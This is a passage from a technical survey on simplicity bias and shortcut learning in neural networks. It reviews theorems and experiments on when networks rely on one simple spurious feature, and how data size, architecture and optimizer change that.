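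This result seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' remark that a large-margin network should weight the linear and slab features equally, because the two papers define margin differently. Shah and colleagues mean the distance from an example to the decision boundary, which increases when the network uses more features. Training in the rich regime instead maximizes the network's smallest output in the correct direction for a fixed total size of weights, and slab features need larger weights to produce the same output.

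Suppose γ = 1, the slab coordinates take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the weights of each unit have length 1. A network using only the linear coordinate reaches a margin of √2/4, or about 0.35. The best network using one slab coordinate reaches only 0.1, because it needs a different kind of unit for each side of the slab, and each kind outputs zero on half the positive examples. It must also use some of its weight to produce a constant negative output for the class in the middle.

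A unit that adds up a thousand slab coordinates does not respond more strongly, on average, than a unit that uses one. It has to spread its fixed weight over all of them, and on a typical positive example their plus and minus signs partly cancel. Morwani and colleagues' proof relies on the same limit. They construct a set of test points on which no unit of fixed size can do better, on average, than the two units that depend only on the linear coordinate.

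The condition on γ matters because the comparison depends on the scale of the linear feature. With γ below about 0.2, the linear coordinate alone has a smaller margin than a single slab, so the maximum-margin network cannot rely only on that coordinate. Early training may still favour the linear feature at that scale, and later training would then have to undo that preference.

The theorem also depends on there being only one linear feature. If two coordinates each took the values −1 and 1 according to the label, a network using both would reach a margin of 0.43, compared with 0.35 for a network using either alone. The maximum-margin solution would therefore use both, as the two-feature model does at α = 1. So the proof supports the claim that networks ignore features more complex than the simplest one, but not the claim that they ignore equally simple ones.

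Morwani and colleagues proved a weaker version for the "lazy" regime, in which the weights of a very wide network hardly move. It applies only to the data with slab values of exactly −1, 0 and 1, and requires γ ≥ 7 and many coordinates. Under these conditions, the predicted label is guaranteed to follow the linear coordinate, but the exact output is not.

### A shortcut beside an XOR

In these theorems, every feature is perfectly predictive. Spurious features usually have exceptions, and the two-feature model suggests that these exceptions should eventually correct the network. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied the case where the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

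Each input in their model is a string of d values, each −1 or 1. The XOR of the first two values determines the label. The third value is a linear spurious feature that agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise. They train both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

The spurious feature grows in three stages.

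1. In a very short opening stage, each unit's weight on the spurious coordinate takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially, because each layer's growth is proportional to the size of the other. The XOR weights grow by a similar factor per step, but the extra push they get from the data is smaller by a factor of about √d. As with the slab, no single input of an XOR correlates with the label. By the end of this stage the network's prediction is simply the third value.
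3. For the rest of training, the spurious weights grow more slowly because they already fit most of the examples. The fitted examples also stop driving the XOR weights, whose growth falls off exponentially as the margin increases.

If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. Up to small factors, the network trains for as many steps as would be enough to learn the XOR if the spurious feature were absent. Learning the spurious feature first therefore prevents the network from learning the XOR in that time.

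The requirement on λ is severe because it means that exceptions become vanishingly rare. When λ stays constant, the spurious margin stops growing at log((1 − λ)/λ), where the gradient from the exceptions balances the gradient from the examples that follow the rule. With λ = 0.1 this is about 2.2, the same point at which the spurious contribution in the two-feature model would stop if the core weight were still zero. From then on the exceptions keep the XOR weights growing. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that these weights grow at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is 0.40 for λ = 0.1, 0.09 for λ = 0.01 and 0.014 for λ = 0.001, so a network trained with one exception per thousand examples takes far longer to recover than one trained with one per ten.

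Their simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units broadly fit this. With λ = 0.1, the spurious weights dominated and the XOR weights stayed small throughout the run they show. With a larger λ, several units learned the XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still kept the spurious feature, which some units carried while others carried the XOR. There is not yet a full proof for constant λ.

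### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The neural tangent kernel is another tool for analysing which feature a network learns first. It measures, for any two inputs, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, and the network learns separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue.

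Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to linear networks on data that form Gaussian clusters. Most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut, and a few to clusters that contradict it. They proved that the eigenfunctions aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster. They also proved that the shortcut can keep more influence after training converges.

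The size of that lasting influence depends on how spread out each cluster is. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is π/(s + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with shares of 0.95 and 0.05. If s = 1, the final weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of about ten to one. If s = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83, nearly equal. Learning speed is proportional to s + π, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction only about twice as fast when s = 1 but 16 times as fast when s = 0.01. A network can therefore learn one feature much earlier than another and still end up relying on both almost equally.

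Lim and colleagues derive this result for squared error, which does not push margins towards infinity, and show that the shortcut can dominate the decision boundary even with an output penalty such as spectral decoupling. Gradient starvation and maximum margins are therefore not the only reasons a network can come to rely on a shortcut.

However, every feature in a linear network is linear, so none is simpler than another in the sense of needing fewer linear pieces. Gradient descent here favours directions that are common or large in the data. For nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental. In small convolutional networks, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues focused on the coloured patch in digit images, the background in Waterbirds and the edges of the face in CelebA. Lim and colleagues also compared labels in several image sets and found that the shortcut label was less predictive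 than the core label but more closely aligned with the top eigenfunctions. They treat this alignment as a measure of availability.

### What remains unproved for deep networks

None of the proofs that networks rely only on the simplest feature covers a network with more than one hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues say they stopped at one hidden layer because theorists thoroughly understand how very wide networks of that depth train and where they converge, but have no comparable understanding of deeper ones. They leave extending the proofs to deeper networks as an open problem.

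Theorists have analysed deeper networks only by simplifying them. The tangent kernel applies at any depth, but it describes networks whose internal features barely change, and deep networks are useful largely because they learn new features. Deep linear networks do change internally, but they can compute only linear functions. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns the components of its task one at a time, strongest first, under ordinary gradient descent but not under every optimizer.

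Even small nonlinear networks are hard to analyse in full. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and Li, 2026) follows a network of two ReLU units as it learns to imitate another of the same size. Here too, the easy direction comes first: both units move towards a point halfway between the two directions they need to find, and stall there. That direction does not fit the data on its own, so enough error remains for the units to separate and learn the harder distinction.

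The proofs also don't establish how many features a network uses. Shah and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues, and LaBonte and Muthukumar each study data with a single linear feature and prove that the network favours it over more complex ones. Fazla and Hashemi allow many spurious features, but their analysis covers only the very start of training, when all of these features grow at once. No theorem gives the number of features a deep network will rely on at the end of training when it has a hundred spurious features of similar simplicity to choose from.

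## Experiments in which networks rely on the simplest feature alone

No proof gives the number of features a deep network uses, so the first premise of the reply has to rest on experiments. In the best-known experiments, networks used a single feature and ignored all the others, even when the others predicted the label just as well.

### The scrambling test

Shah and colleagues test whether a trained network relies on a feature by scrambling it. In each test example, they replace the feature's value with the value from another random example and leave the rest of the input unchanged. The feature still takes its usual values but no longer carries any information about the label. If accuracy on a two-class task drops to 50%, the network depends on that feature. They then scramble every other feature and leave the first one intact. If the outputs stay the same, the network ignores the others.

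A network can rely on a feature even if scrambling that feature doesn't change its accuracy. In the two-feature model with no exceptions, scrambling the core feature lowers the margin by two-fifths on half of the examples, but every prediction is still correct. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities, and the AUC, which measures how well those outputs rank one class above the other (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). They count a network as ignoring a feature only if scrambling it leaves the accuracy, logits and AUC essentially unchanged.

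### One linear feature and up to 249 slabs

The main synthetic dataset has 50,000 examples with 50 features each. One feature is linear, the other 49 are 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to predict the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers on these data. Scrambling the linear feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in every network, while scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, scrambling the slab features also left the logits unchanged.

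Networks can also rely on the simplest feature alone when that feature is nonlinear. In a second dataset, which had one 5-slab feature and multiple 7-slab features, the networks used only the 5-slab feature, even though they had ignored 5-slab features when a linear feature was present.

Even with 249 slabs and only one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear feature. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

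Shah and colleagues tried four activation functions with three optimizers, added dropout and weight decay, and scaled the initial weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size. The networks used only the simplest feature each time. The result changed only when they started from a network that already classified the data using slabs and then trained it on data with a linear feature added. That network came to use the linear feature but kept some of its reliance on the slabs. When the starting weights were less than halfway from random weights to those of the slab network, the trained network again used the linear feature alone. The exception matters in practice because many networks start from pretrained weights.

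A second test supported the result of the scrambling test. Shah and colleagues searched for one small change to the input that would make the predictions wrong on every example. For the networks trained on the linear and slab features, 99.6% of that change fell on the linear feature. All three types of network were vulnerable to essentially the same change, so they relied on the same feature.

These experiments did not include Transformers. According to Paren, Peters and colleagues (2026) later found that Transformers have a simplicity bias so extreme that they fail to learn from some noisy datasets the researchers constructed.

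### Handwritten digits joined to cars and trucks

For a test closer to real images, Shah and colleagues joined pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Every image in one class showed a 0 above a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck. They trained four common image networks, including ResNet-50, on 50,000 such images.

Scrambling the digits reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52, while scrambling the vehicles left it at 1.00 and barely changed the logits. The same happened with the digits 1 and 4, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks. Yet the vehicles were also predictive, as GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, classified 95.4% of images correctly when given only the vehicle half.

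The comparison between the two halves was somewhat uneven, however, because the digits were more predictive for these networks as well as simpler. The digits allowed almost perfect accuracy, so a network that had learned them could gain almost nothing in accuracy from the vehicles.

Changing the training method can change what a network learns. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the joined images in successive rounds of projected gradient descent, which restricts how the weights can move. Information about the vehicles was much easier to read from the middle layers of networks from late rounds than from early ones. However, this result only concerns what the layers contain, and in a separate test on data from a different distribution, ensembles trained this way did no better than ordinary ones.

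### A simple feature that is wrong one time in twenty

In a third experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature the least predictive one. The data had 40,000 examples and 50 features. One was a noisy linear feature that allows at most 95% accuracy, and the other 49 were 7-slab features, each of which allows 100%. The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes and, for each size, tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, with up to 10 million updates per run.

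The best networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new data. Scrambling the noisy linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When the data lacked that feature, networks of the same sizes reached about 100% by using the slabs, so adding a simple feature had lowered accuracy.

The analysis of gradient descent suggested that exceptions to a shortcut should eventually push a network towards a better feature. Here a single cut on the linear feature gets about 2,000 training examples wrong, which should be a strong push. But the networks memorized most of these exceptions, reaching between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data without learning a rule that worked on new examples. Once memorized, an example contributes little to the gradient. Stronger weight decay prevented the memorization, but the networks still did not use the slabs, and their accuracy stayed at 95% on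 both training and test data even after 10 million updates.

Shah and colleagues add that their search does not rule out a version of gradient descent that avoids relying on the simplest feature alone. The amount of data could matter too, since Marty and colleagues found that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows.

### Why ensembles and adversarial training did not help

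An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps if they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisier, so that it predicted the label only 75% of the time, and trained several networks on it alongside noiseless 7-slab features. Every network relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

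Ensembles did help on a dataset made only of 5-slab features, all equally simple, where networks with different random initial weights relied on different slabs. With a small training set, each network alone scored about 75%, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by roughly 15% and 20%. This result complicates the reply to the environment theorem, because when several spurious features are equally simple, chance partly determines which one a network uses. Testing one trained network can therefore undercount the features that training might select.

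Adversarial training, the other remedy tested, trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. A network that relies on many features should be harder to fool, because the attacker has to alter all of them. The test data had ten 5-slab features, whose classes sat close together, and ten 7-slab features, whose classes were further apart. A classifier using all twenty could withstand changes of size up to 0.62, and one using only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, but scrambling the 7-slabs had no effect on them. When the attacks in training reached 0.30, where the 5-slabs alone were no longer enough, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

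On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 98–99%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. (One of their appendix tables lists accuracies of about 50% after scrambling the vehicles, for ordinary training as well. That contradicts their text and their other tables, and the column probably shows the effect of scrambling the digits.)

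### How many directions a classifier head uses

The experimenters designed all of these datasets to have known features. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), earlier ways of measuring simplicity bias all depend on such carefully controlled datasets. Morwani and colleagues devised a version of the scrambling test that does not need a list of features, so they could apply it to ordinary photographs.

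One experiment used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained only a classifier head with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. Each hidden unit responds to one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers, or one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. If all 100 units respond to combinations of the same few directions, the head can use only those directions.

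Morwani and colleagues took the few directions that accounted for most of the hidden layer's weights. They then made artificial inputs by combining one image's component along these directions with another image's component along the remaining directions. If the head relies only on the chosen directions, its prediction should match the first image's label. Finally, they trained a new head on only the remaining directions.

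| Image set | Directions kept | Accuracy on normal inputs | After scrambling all other directions | After scrambling the kept directions | New head using only the other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of ImageNet object | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Joined digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |
| Ten kinds of ImageNet object | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |

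For Waterbirds, three directions out of 2,048 gave almost the full accuracy. Scrambling those three reduced accuracy to 62.5%, about chance level. About 77% of the birds in the training set are landbirds, and the accuracy figures weight each group by its share of that set, so guessing in the same proportions without looking at the picture would score about 64%. The last column shows that the other directions also held much information about the label, which the first head did not use.

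Two heads trained independently made nearly the same mistakes. On Waterbirds, the less accurate head misclassified about 97% of the examples that the more accurate head got wrong. The overlap fell to about 85% when Morwani and colleagues removed the first head's directions before training the second, and an ensemble of two heads trained this way was more robust to random noise.

Scrambling the other directions still changed the heads' logits by 25% to 39%, so the heads would fail the stricter test that Shah and colleagues applied to their networks. The number of directions a network uses also depends on its initial weights. In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move, the hidden layer still responded to many directions, and Morwani and colleagues had to search for a small set that determined the predictions. They needed 1, 6, 2 and 15 directions for the four image datasets in the table,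 and for the ten-class dataset, scrambling the rest still lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.3%.

### What a direction can hide

These counts support the reply less than they appear to, because one direction can combine many features. A linear classifier for two classes always depends on exactly one direction, however many features it uses. The two-feature model, for example, uses one direction by this method, though both features affect its output. A linear classifier for ten classes has ten weighted sums, so it uses at most ten directions. The heads in the table used one direction for two of the two-class sets and ten for the ten-class set, as a linear classifier would. For two of the image sets, Morwani and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the head's decision boundary in its two main directions, and the line reproduced 96% and 97% of the decisions. The heads were therefore close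 to linear, so each direction they used could combine dozens of features.

A head that depends on one direction could still be using a hundred spurious features at once, because a blend of features is a single direction. The sum of blueness and reeds in the lake and marsh archives is one such blend. Blends that look stable, as this one does, matter most for the environment theorem.

A direction can also mix core and spurious features, so the Waterbirds result does not show whether the head was using the bird or the background. The head's accuracy does not show this either, because it is weighted by training proportions. About 95% of the training images have matching bird and background, so a classifier that used only the background could score about 95%.

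The frozen backbone also limits the experiment. The 2,048 numbers come from earlier training on ImageNet, and the experiment measures only how a small head uses them. This is a fair model of the common practice of adapting a large pretrained network by retraining its last layers, but it gives little evidence about which features a deep network selects when all its layers learn together. When the head had two or three hidden layers, the number of directions still fell during training, but it fell less in the early layers.

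### Two readings of the same result

The synthetic data of Shah and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because each feature is separate and known. When the data had one linear feature and 249 slab features, the network used only one of the 250. Whether this result supports the reply to the theorem depends on which feature is the core one.

If the linear feature is core and the 249 slabs are spurious, a network trained in the ordinary way on a single environment uses none of the slabs, so none need to be excluded. The theorem's count would require 250 environments if it carried over to this setting. If instead the linear feature is spurious and the slabs are core, the network uses the only spurious feature and none of the 249 core ones, and its accuracy falls to chance as soon as the linear feature stops predicting the label. The training run is identical in both cases, so training accuracy cannot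 distinguish them.

Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Colour is a simple spurious feature in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted into five classes, because 99.5% of the training digits in each class have that class's own colour. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small convolutional network trained on this dataset in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 20.1%, about chance for five classes. The network got every image wrong in the worst combination of digit and colour.

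This only partly undercuts the reply, which proposes excluding the few spurious features that a network relies on. After the exclusion, the network may start to use a core feature that it had not used before. The networks of Shah and colleagues learned the slabs when the data had no linear feature. On real images, whether a network turns to the core feature or to the next shortcut depends on what else the data contain. But a developer who does not know that a shortcut exists has no reason to exclude it, and total reliance on it then does the most damage.

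### Why a single shortcut is easier to find

A network that relies entirely on one shortcut at least fails in a way that is easy to notice. If the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training and then becomes uninformative, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and one batch of labelled data from the new source is enough to reveal the problem. A network that takes a majority vote of five such shortcuts stays at 100% after one or two of them become uninformative, and is still at 87.5% after three. It is more robust to small changes, but a developer could test it in several new environments without learning that it uses shortcuts.

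Shah and colleagues point out that a network relying on one feature stays confident when all the other features contradict it, so methods that look for unusual outputs can miss the change in the data. Finding the shortcut requires either labelled data from another environment or exceptions to it in the training data.

Yang and colleagues showed how to use the exceptions. In their theoretical model, each image is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, a wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model, and the spurious feature dominates its output under essentially the same condition as after the first update of the two-feature model.

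Because the spurious feature dominates, the network gives images that have it very different outputs from the exceptions, and the two groups separate within the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A second theorem gives a condition under which the network still barely uses the core feature at the end of this early phase. The condition depends on the ratio of each feature's noise to its size. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on typical examples, where the target is 1 or −1. The theorem covers only the early phase of training.

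Their method, SPARE, applies this in two stages. It first trains a network for one or two epochs and clusters the images of each class by the network's outputs. It then trains while sampling images from small clusters more often, which weakens the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and spurious feature on which the network does worst.

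| Image set | Shortcut | Ordinary training | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 62.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 47.7% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | Background and a nearby object | 28.4% | 76.9% |

On Waterbirds, SPARE slightly outperformed group distributionally robust optimization, which scored 89.9% in the same comparison and needs a background label for every training image. SPARE does not need those labels, although on these benchmarks Yang and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the epoch at which to form the clusters.

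The results on UrbanCars support the idea that one shortcut is easier to mitigate than two. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the scenery and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the label in most training images. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images that a first network misclassifies. Selecting those images after two epochs instead of one reduced the accuracy drop on cars with an unusual object from 13.3 points to 5.3, but increased the drop on cars with an unusual background from 8.1 points to 23.3. SPARE kept both drops below 6 points, but its worst-group accuracy was still lower than on any image set with a single shortcut.

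SPARE can also reveal shortcuts that nobody has labelled. Yang and colleagues ran it on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and examined the clusters from a few early epochs. The insect clusters showed that the network was using green leaves to identify insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. Ordinary training gave 80.8% accuracy on the frog images that went against this correlation. SPARE raised it to 92.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

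Early detection of this kind depends on the training data containing exceptions. In Colored MNIST, one exception in every 200 images was enough. The joined digits and vehicles have no exceptions, since every 0 sits above a car and every 1 above a truck. Clustering the network's outputs can't separate images that fit the digit pattern from images that fit the vehicle pattern, because every image fits both. Finding out which half the network uses requires data from another environment, where some 0s sit above trucks.

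## What decides whether a network uses one feature or several

Shah and colleagues got networks to rely on a single feature by training them on data with two classes, tens of thousands of examples, and one feature much simpler than the rest. Other researchers have varied the amount of data, the architecture, the optimizer and how features divide up the classes. Each of these can change how many features a network uses, and some also change which ones.

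### The amount of data

Marty and colleagues explain the role of data in terms of compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N photographs to someone who already has the photographs. The sender can describe a predictor and then add, for each photograph, the bits needed to correct its guess. A crude predictor is short to describe but needs many corrections, and an elaborate one is the reverse. The sender wants the lowest total:

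total cost = bits to describe the predictor + N × excess bits per label.

Excess bits are those beyond what a perfect predictor would need, since even a perfect predictor may need some bits if labels are partly random. The first term is the description length introduced earlier, which doesn't depend on the number of photographs, N. The second term grows in proportion to N. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves roughly like the predictor with the lowest total, so the features it uses should depend on N.

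A hypothetical set of bird photographs allows three predictors. One uses only the background, another uses only the bird's shape, and the third uses both, along with faint traces of the camera that show which archive a picture came from and therefore how reliable the background is.

| Predictor | Bits to describe | Excess bits per label | Total at N = 500 | Total at N = 10,000 | Total at N = 500,000 |
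|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 200 | 0.5 | 450 | 5,200 | 250,200 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 51,000 |
| Shape, background and camera traces | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Using the background takes the fewest bits up to 2,000 photographs, where the background and the shape both take 1,200 bits. The shape then takes the fewest up to 100,000 photographs, where it and the camera traces both take 11,000 bits. As the data grows, the feature that takes the fewest bits therefore changes from a simple, weak shortcut to the shape, and then to a complex spurious feature that took too many bits with less data.

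The point at which the network switches features depends on how well each feature predicts the label. If the background left only 0.2 excess bits per label, the network would switch to the shape at 8,000 photographs instead of 2,000. If the background were as accurate as the shape, the network would never switch. This fits the case of the joined digits and vehicles, where the digit always predicts the label. Qiu, Kuang and Goel varied the strength of the spurious correlation directly. Marty and colleagues note that more diverse training environments make the switch happen earlier because they weaken the shortcut.

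The network may also never rely on the core feature alone, however much data it has. If the third predictor took only 1,100 bits to describe, the network would switch directly from the background to the camera traces at 1,800 photographs, because the shape alone would never give the shortest total description.

The same arithmetic may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks still relied on a linear feature with 95% accuracy after training on 40,000 examples. That feature was uninformative for one example in ten, so relying on it adds about 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits in total. If a 7-slab rule takes more than 4,000 bits to describe, the linear feature still gives the shorter total description. This is a guess, because Shah and colleagues did not measure the description length of the slabs.

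### Testing the compression account

Marty and colleagues tested their account on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments, one with high digits in red and low digits in green, and the other with the colours reversed.

For the colour test, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit always determined it. For the watermark test, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit to 85% accuracy, and added a watermark to each image, a column of 32 pixels drawn from one of 50 patterns belonging to its environment. The watermark alone does not predict the label, but a network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify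 the environment and then use the colour to determine the correct label.

The researchers trained MLPs with two hidden layers on data sets of many sizes and measured how much the networks relied on each feature by scrambling it. In the colour test, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when data were plentiful. In the watermark test, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate data set sizes and then fell as the networks learned the watermarks.

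Separately, they estimated the total cost of each predictor and calculated where the predictor with the lowest cost should change. They repeated the comparison with noisier colours, noisier digits, and between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per environment. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Noisier colours made the switch to the digit happen earlier, and larger sets of watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark.

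This is good evidence for the account, but only in a narrow setting. The MLPs were small because estimating description length requires training a new network at each data size. The account also compares predictors that use separate features, so it implies abrupt switches, whereas the real networks changed gradually and used some of both features near each switching point. Whether a network uses one feature or two can therefore depend on how close its training set size is to a switching point.

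Marty and colleagues conclude that, contrary to usual practice, limiting the training data can keep a network relying on a simple core feature. Doing this deliberately would be hard, because it requires knowing in advance what the features are and how complex they are. They also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to describe, since a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure needed to describe them. That should help networks use complex core features, but the argument also applies to complex spurious ones.

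### The architecture

The compression account treats the learner as fixed, but which functions are simple depends on the architecture. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that Transformers are more biased towards functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The sensitivity of a function of bits is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over inputs. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the parity of four bits has a sensitivity of 4. Transformers with random weights already show this bias, so training cannot be its only source.

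A function can have low sensitivity and still use many features. A majority vote of five bits has a sensitivity of 1.875, while an XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2. A network biased towards low sensitivity could learn a majority vote of five simple features rather than an XOR of two.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, studied how this tendency affects networks trained on inputs with errors. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, flipped some of the bits at random, trained networks on the corrupted strings and tested them on clean ones. One task was to find the majority of 5 bits hidden among 20 or 40. Across 300 training runs for each architecture, the median Transformer did better than the best LSTM at modest noise levels. When the task was the parity of 4 bits out of 20, only Transformers learned the rule from noisy inputs.

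These rules are unusual because the parity of some bits, or the majority of an odd number of them, is still the best predictor when the inputs are noisy. For most rules, noise can change the best predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. Even when a network sees three 1s, the true bits were all 1 only 34% of the time, so the best guess is always 0 and depends on none of the three features.

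Peters and colleagues found the same problem in 3,200 randomly chosen rules with 5 to 8 relevant bits. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but mostly failed to learn the true rule. The more sensitive the true rule was relative to the best predictor for noisy data, the worse they did. However, the simpler predictor was usually also more accurate on the noisy data, so any good learner would have tended to learn it.

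To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues tested a rule with a much simpler rival that predicts the noisy data almost equally well. The Transformers learned the rival. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorizing the training examples. Adding a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity let the Transformers learn the true rule, but only when the term's weight fell in a narrow range. The reward generally did not help when the simpler rule was much more accurate on noisy data. In this test, then, simplicity decided between two rules that the data could barely distinguish.

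Paren extended this work by comparing Transformers with MLPs. Each feature in Paren's data is a string of d bits, and the parity of a hidden half of the bits determines the label. Longer strings are less available because there are more possible halves to search.

With one noise-free feature and 10,000 training steps, the MLP learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also learned strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more examples because they slowed its training. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, it classified only 50.6% of its training data correctly. When every batch consisted of new examples, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits.

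Increasing the number of training steps in proportion to the amount of data largely fixed this. The longest string the Transformer learned reliably then rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. The compression account needs a similar qualification, because a network can only switch to a predictor that compresses the data better if it trains for long enough to find it.

Paren also trained the networks on a data set in which each of five weak features (2 to 6 bits) agreed with the label 60% of the time and one strong feature always did. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted their training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits (14 when the weak features had only 2). With unlimited new examples, the MLP improved, while the Transformer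 often did worse.

The difference between the architectures also depended on the amount of data. Another data set had five features, ranging from a 4-bit feature that was 60% predictive to a 12-bit feature that was 100% predictive, and a tenth of the examples could only be classified with the most complex one. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached about 78% accuracy, far above the best MLP, because the MLPs overfitted. With more data, the MLPs overtook the Transformers, though no network came close to 100%.

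At the same width setting, Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. Every run used Adam or its close variant AdamW, so the results may not carry over to other optimizers.

### The optimizer

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small batch of examples. Adam, the usual alternative, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones. If a network relies on a strong simple feature over others because its gradients are larger, Adam should reduce that feature's advantage.

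Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found in theory and in experiments that the optimizer affects how many features a network uses. They analysed a network with one hidden layer on a blurred version of the slab data, in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below. Under gradient descent, all the hidden units line up with the linear coordinate. Under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, some units point diagonally, and the network uses both coordinates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss.

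In one experiment, the colour of a small patch in the corner of each image indicated the label, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. A network trained with SGD then scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%. The researchers also used images that joined a digit to a vehicle. The vehicle always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. In the worst group, where the two disagreed, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Even with Adam, the networks followed the digit for most of these images. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy in that group to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam, so both networks contained far more information about the vehicles than they had used.

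*To Use or not to Use Muon* complicates this picture. Muon is a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix and rescales every update to be equally large in all the directions it changes.

In the two-layer linear network mentioned earlier, gradient descent learns strong components first, because a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn. Under a simplified Muon, every component grows as t², where t is the training time, until it reaches its full strength. With strengths of 9 and 1, the weak component is fully learned at t = 1, when the strong one has reached only a ninth of its strength. Muon therefore doesn't learn strong features first, but it also learns weak spurious features early.

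One test of this used handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position gave away the label. On images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, a network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. SGD's bias helped here because the digit was the stronger feature. When the pixel was made brighter, SGD favoured the pixel and Muon did better. Adam could also do worse than SGD. Muon also overtook SGD as the pixel got brighter when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained it.

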